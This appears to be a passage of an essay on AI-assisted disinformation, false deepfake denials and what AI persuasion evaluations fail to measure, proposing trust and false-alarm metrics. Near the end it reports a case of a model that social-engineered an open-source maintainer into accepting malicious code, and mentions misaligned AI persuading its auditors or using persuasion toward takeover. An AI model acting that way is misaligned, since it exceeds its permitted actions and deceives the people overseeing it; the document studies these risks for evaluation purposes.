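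Ordinary checking worked better than software. PolitiFact (2026) matched the beams and shelves in the video to older pictures of the café. The deepfake detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI. Another team got mixed results from its analysis but found a 2026 date on the café's payment terminal, which ruled out old footage. The café also confirmed the visit, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* (2026).

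Whether the false claims worked depends on what the people making them wanted. *Benjamin Netanyahu Is Dead Rumours Explained* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a monitoring firm's count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count includes jokes and debunkings, and nobody seems to have measured how many people believed the rumour, but the claims took up a head of government's time during a war. Some of the people spreading them probably believed them, but a hostile government would benefit whether or not they did.

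In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to set off a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues. But the same kind of claim failed for the Sudanese politician in Mohamed's study, whom many commenters already distrusted. A denial's success probably depends a lot on how much its audience trusts the person making it, or wants it to be true.

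### Whether the public's trust pays for it

A politician who falsely calls a report fake can gain some support, at least when the report is written, and can make opponents less certain. Schiff and colleagues found no significant change in trust in the media in the four experiments that compared denials with silence, even though each denial accuses somebody of publishing a falsehood.

Trust had limited room to fall in these experiments, since only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media. The researchers also removed most signs of which outlet had reported the scandal, whereas real politicians usually attack a particular newspaper or broadcaster. Hameleers and Marquart cite other experiments in which accusations of disinformation lowered trust in the accused outlet, an effect that a question about "the media" in general could miss.

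In the third experiment, however, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial that stressed uncertainty than after an apology, and 0.09 lower after a plain denial. Since denials didn't lower trust compared with silence, the most likely explanation is that the apology raised it by confirming that journalists had told the truth. If so, a politician who falsely denies a story deprives the press of the trust it would have gained from an apology.

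Grohmann and colleagues found no significant effect on media trust, but this doesn't contradict the American result. Average trust in their study was about 0.1 standard deviations lower after the deepfake claim than after the apology, which is close to Schiff and colleagues' figure. With a sample of 182, the study could reliably detect only differences about four times as large. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but this may be because people who distrust the media are quicker to call a video fake.

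All of these results show the effect of a single denial. Nobody has tested whether years of denials would gradually reduce trust in the media, or whether voters would eventually stop believing a politician who calls everything fake.

In the experiment that flooded people with false headlines, trust in the news fell while belief in individual headlines stayed the same. False denials seem instead to lower belief in the true story being denied, by about 8 percentage points in the clearest test, while hardly changing general trust in the media. A poll about trust in the media would therefore miss most of what a politician gains from a false denial and most of what voters lose, which is the ability to hold the politician to account for something that really happened.

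## What AI safeguards should measure

Many of the tests that AI companies run could miss the damage a false denial does, as could a poll about trust in the media. The tests measure whether people come to believe what a model argues for, or whether users ask a model for forbidden help, but not whether people stop believing true things.

### What developers and public testers measure now

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system's output changes people's stated beliefs or choices. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a thorough one, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In their first experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI that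 argued for the stance, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat, compared with 4.7 points for members of the public. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters they had coached, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

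Google DeepMind (2026) uses a similar design. Its researchers measure each participant's attitude before and after randomly assigning them to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, explicit and non-explicit steering. They also look at behaviour afterwards. They report both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants and also describes its subject as changes in people's behaviours and beliefs.

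Developers also count what users ask for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its model Claude from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. In a sample of that size, 0.002% would be about five conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from a third of 0.002% to more than double it. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the share about elections or voting passed 5% on Election Day but that misuse stayed rare.

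A low rate of bad requests is a good sign, but it doesn't measure how much harm the few successful ones did. One person could use a single conversation to write material for hundreds of accounts, like the 1,200-account network that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found.

Refusals have a similar limitation. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked for edits to status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so those operations evidently had other resources. A refusal test also works best on requests that look bad, but much of an attack on trust could consist of requests that look harmless, such as a request for fifty polite emails asking a newsroom to check a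 video.

Companies also publish the cases they catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains case studies of covert influence operations with names like "Trolling Stone" and "Fish Food". These are useful to investigators, but the number of cases depends on how hard a company looks. Detector accuracy, the remaining common measure, can be high even when most of the footage a detector flags is real.

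### How safety frameworks define the harm

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks. It planned to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue rather than a core risk.

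OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation in May 2026 with a second framework, which explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines harmful manipulation to include election interference and campaigns that "undermine democratic processes", which would cover an attack on trust. But it sets risk tiers only for other harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe harm from manipulation is. The company says it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to address influence operations than testing before release.

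This may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, still includes monitoring in the company's approach, along with model alignment, isolated test environments and safeguards that block misuse.

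Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and told reporters it had built new manipulation evaluations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

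Google's threshold is poorly suited to attacks on trust in two ways. First, it covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", but a voter who sees a forged video on social media never interacts with the model that made it. Second, Google argues against very costly security for such models partly because society has defences against large-scale misuse. Those defences presumably include journalists, fact-checkers and election officials, so a campaign that discredited them would weaken the protection Google's argument relies on.

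None of the measures described so far covers lost trust, although the definitions allow for it because distrust is itself a belief. Testers could close this gap with the existing method by asking about a statement such as "the county counts votes honestly" instead of a policy stance. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, already noted that trust can erode without measurable changes in belief.

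### Two campaigns and one alarm

Suppose an election office sends out a genuine notice that a town's polling station has moved. Two AI-assisted campaigns then target the town. Campaign A repeats a single false claim, that the county's machines switch votes. Campaign B makes the same claim but buries it among fake notices with wrong addresses, a crudely forged memo and posts that call every message from the office a scam. Researchers randomly assign people to see material from Campaign A, Campaign B or neither, and then ask them how likely two statements are to be true.

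| Average belief, 0 to 100 | Neither campaign | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machines switch votes (false) | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| The polling station has moved (true) | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Difference | 60 | 54 | 52 |

A persuasion evaluation would measure only beliefs about the machines. It would flag A for its 6-point effect and pass B as harmless. But B cut belief in the genuine notice by 8 points, and people who reject that notice may go to the wrong building on election day. B did slightly more damage than A when judged by the difference between the two ratings.

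The two campaigns also cause errors in opposite directions. If the figures were percentages of people who accept each statement, the response bias c, which is negative when people are too ready to say "true" and positive when they are too ready to say "false", would be zero at the start, −0.10 under A and +0.13 under B. Both biases would be small.

Asking people whether they believe a particular true notice has an advantage over asking whether they trust the office that issued it, because only the first question has a right answer. The office may deserve less trust, but a person who rejects a true notice is still mistaken, however understandable their suspicion.

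### Candidate measures

Misinformation researchers have already argued for several ways to detect damage like campaign B's, though mostly for testing fact-checks and warnings. Applying them to AI models extends that work. The last column of the table lists who has argued for each measure in print, or marks it as an inference from other findings.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead | Where the idea comes from |
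|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in authentic content | People rate genuine notices, reports and footage after exposure | The chosen items may be unusually easy or obscure | Guay and colleagues |
| Response bias | People judge a mix of true and false items | A mix with too many false items makes suspicion look sensible | Batailler and colleagues; Tay and colleagues |
| Trust in a named institution | People rate one election office or court, not "the government" | The institution may have earned the distrust | Inference; Hoes and colleagues asked similar questions about fact-checks |
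| False alarms | Testers count how often people, detectors or chatbots call genuine footage fake | Anyone told to look for fakes finds more of them | Pasternak and colleagues for people; inference for chatbots |
| Time and cost to verify | Testers time fact-checkers from receipt to correct verdict | Staff may hurry in a drill and make more mistakes | Inference |
| Persistence | The same people answer again a week later | The most distrustful people may not come back | Tay and colleagues |
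| Agreement on basic facts | Rival parties' voters answer the same factual questions | Both sides may agree on something false | Inference from Farrell and Schneier |

False alarms by chatbots are the easiest thing to measure first, because the test needs no human participants. During the rumours about Benjamin Netanyahu's death, the chatbot Grok told people that a real video was a deepfake. A developer could give its model several hundred genuine clips, photographs and election notices and count how often the model calls them fake or doubtful. The sample has to be fairly large, because a model that makes no such mistakes on 300 items could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Estimating a rate of around 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 items. The items also need to be new, or the model may recognise them from its training.

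The developer would have to run the same test on fakes, since a model that labels everything real would get a perfect score on genuine clips. Many users would be worse off with such a model. Pasternak and colleagues treat accepting fakes as the primary threat and rejecting authentic content as a secondary one, because a person who is fooled may send money or give away information.

Verification time matters because a model can change the balance of effort between attackers and checkers without persuading anybody. If a model writes a plausible false tip in 10 seconds and a newsroom takes 6 minutes to dismiss it, the newsroom spends 36 times as long as the model. Testers could recruit working fact-checkers, mix AI-made tips with ordinary ones, and record how long each verdict takes and whether it is correct. The same experiment could show whether AI tools help the checkers as much as they help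 the attacker. An average would hide some of the harm, though, because a queue can stay short for weeks and then grow quickly before an election.

Agreement on basic facts comes closest to what Farrell and Schneier mean by common political knowledge. Researchers could ask voters of each party whether observers from both sides may watch the count, or whether officials check machine totals against paper ballots. They should also ask what people think the other party's voters believe. Knowledge is common only if people know that others share it, and a campaign could convince each side that the other has stopped accepting the rules without changing anyone's own answers. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) counts attempts to create or reshape common knowledge as part of persuasion in a broad sense, which suggests persuasion researchers might be open to such a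 measure.

Researchers would need to report each party's accuracy as well as the gap between the parties. If campaign B lowered belief in the genuine notice by 8 points among Democrats and Republicans alike, the gap would not change.

Of all the measures, trust in an institution most needs to be checked against behaviour, because people's answers to pollsters have no consequences for them. One option is to pay participants for a correct answer about a voting deadline and offer them a link to the election office's page. Those who distrust the office may look elsewhere or guess. This test would be roughly comparable to the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. However, some people would ignore the link because they thought they already knew the answer.

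To test a model rather than a real campaign, researchers would have to ask it for material like campaign B's and show the results to volunteers. The volunteers could leave with less confidence in their own election office, an ethical problem that is milder in a study of policy opinions. Telling them afterwards that the material was fake may not fully repair the damage. In the German experiment with audio and video, learning about the deepfake was what lowered the credibility of such media. Researchers could use an election office in an invented country, but volunteers would have no history of trust in it, so the results might not carry over to a real one.

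### How many people a study needs

Effects on trust tend to be small, so a study needs many participants to detect them. For two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect to detect | People in each group |
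|---|---|
| 0.05 standard deviations | about 6,300 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.32 | about 150 |

The last row corresponds to campaign B's 8 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. An effect that large is easy to detect. But the AI quiz at *Süddeutsche Zeitung* lowered trust in the newspaper by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the labels in the German Instagram study raised belief in unlabelled images by about the same amount.

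Small studies are a risk when a developer wants to show that its model is safe. With 400 people in each group, a study would detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations only about 11% of the time. The developer could run that study, find nothing and announce that the model doesn't damage trust. A safety claim should therefore state how large an effect the study can rule out, not just that the result was not statistically significant.

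Researchers can reduce the number by asking the same question before and after. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the 6,300 falls to about 3,200, because much of the difference between people was there from the start. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for earlier attitudes this way. But first asking whether a notice is genuine may alert people to the purpose of the study.

Other requirements push the number up again:

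- If 30% of participants don't return after a week, a study that needs 6,300 answers then has to recruit about 9,000 people per group.
- If researchers test all seven candidate measures and apply a standard correction for doing so, they need about 10,000 per group.
- To show that a campaign affected one party's voters 0.05 standard deviations more than another's, they need about 25,000 per group, even if the parties are equally represented.

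The UK AI Security Institute's 80,000 participants over two years would be enough for about six simple comparisons at 0.05 standard deviations, without adjusting for earlier answers. Using them all this way would be wasteful. An effect of 0.05 from a single exposure is worth detecting mainly if people see such material often and the effects add up, and nobody has shown that they do. For routine tests of new models, 0.1 seems a more sensible target, with larger studies reserved for models that show signs of a problem. Adding a few true statements to a persuasion study that is already running would take even fewer resources.

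### Why the target should be calibrated trust

A safeguard designed only to keep trust high would protect bad institutions as well as good ones. It could lead a model to refuse to help a journalist document real ballot tampering.

Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a source's reliability, avoids this problem, and researchers can measure it at least approximately. They could ask people how many of a source's next 100 statements they expect to be accurate, then compare the answer with the source's record. In an invented example, a campaign lowers the expected number by 10 for both an election office and a partisan website.

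| Source | Accurate, of 100 | Expected before | Expected after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election office | 98 | 90 | 80 | 8 | 18 |
| Partisan website | 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

A survey of trust would record the same loss for the election office and the website. But people had already underrated the election office and overrated the website, so the campaign made the first error worse and corrected the second. The average error would not show this either, since it is 9 points both before and after the campaign.

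Calibration also depends on the subject. Tay and colleagues imagine a source that is right 90% of the time but spreads misinformation about a minority group in the other 10%. Someone who trusts it at 90% on every topic is well calibrated on average, but may still come to believe dangerous things about that group. Tay and colleagues recommend helping people find credible sources for each topic, and want attempts to raise trust to be paired with real improvements in the institution. For example, an election office that publishes its audits gives people a reason to trust it and a way to check whether that trust is deserved.

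Persuasion scores have a similar problem. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A 6-point rise on a policy question could come from either. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so persuasion researchers, unlike those who use verified notices and footage, can't easily tell whether a change was an improvement.

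The weak point of calibration is that somebody has to decide how reliable each source is. Recounts, audits and court findings provide evidence about vote counts. There is much less evidence about a newspaper's political coverage, and some people distrust the organisations that publish fact-checkers' ratings. A government body that scored citizens on their trust in the government would have a conflict of interest. It would be better to restrict these tests to facts that rival parties can check for themselves, even though this leaves out a lot that matters.

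### Whether persuasion is the greater danger

There are serious reasons to concentrate on persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, ranks persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about. Linch thinks AI could soon persuade better than the best humans, and that this may be key to many of the earliest ways AI could take over. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them. The UK AI Security Institute describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

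That model needed one maintainer to trust it and do one specific thing, so spreading doubt would not have helped it much. A maintainer who had become suspicious of everything would have been a harder target. Persuasion evaluations therefore measure something that trust measures would miss, and they should continue, with more questions added.

Persuasion is also easier to measure than lost trust in one respect, because researchers can measure agreement with a stated claim on a single scale. To study lost trust, they have to guess which true things people might stop believing. But even persuasion is hard to assess outside the laboratory. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that in studies frontier models persuade people better than human experts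 do, but argues that there is still no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. Simon also expects real-world influence to be harder than the laboratory results suggest.

These doubts apply equally to tests that measure loss of trust. If a 14-minute chat with a paid participant overstates how well AI can persuade voters, then making participants read a pile of fake notices will overstate how much campaign B would damage their trust. Anyone who dismisses the persuasion results for this reason has the same reason to doubt that a fall in trust in the laboratory proves what a campaign would do to a country.

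### What developers can't see

A developer could adopt every measure in the table and still know little about how its models affect people's trust in institutions. OpenAI's threat report notes that malicious operators seldom limit their activity to one platform and typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. The developer may see the request and the text the model produced, and the social network sees how many accounts displayed the post, but neither knows whether a reader later ignored a genuine notice from the election office.

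This weakens OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring after release. The company is probably right that a pre-release persuasion score is a poor guide to influence operations, which depend on accounts, money and timing as much as on the model. But monitoring mostly catches the people running campaigns. It can show that a company stopped a campaign, but not whether the campaign had done any harm or would have if it had continued.

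Companies could close part of this gap by sharing material from operations they have disrupted. Independent researchers could then show randomly chosen volunteers these real posts instead of invented ones and measure their belief in related true content. The results would still be approximate, because volunteers would see the posts without the accounts, comments and repetition that originally surrounded them. But the studies would provide an estimate of how the posts affect readers, which threat reports lack.

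Developers can examine their own chatbots without anyone else's data. Millions of people now ask these chatbots whether a video is real or where to vote. If a chatbot calls a genuine notice a scam, the company can find, count and fix the mistake because it happened on the company's own platform.
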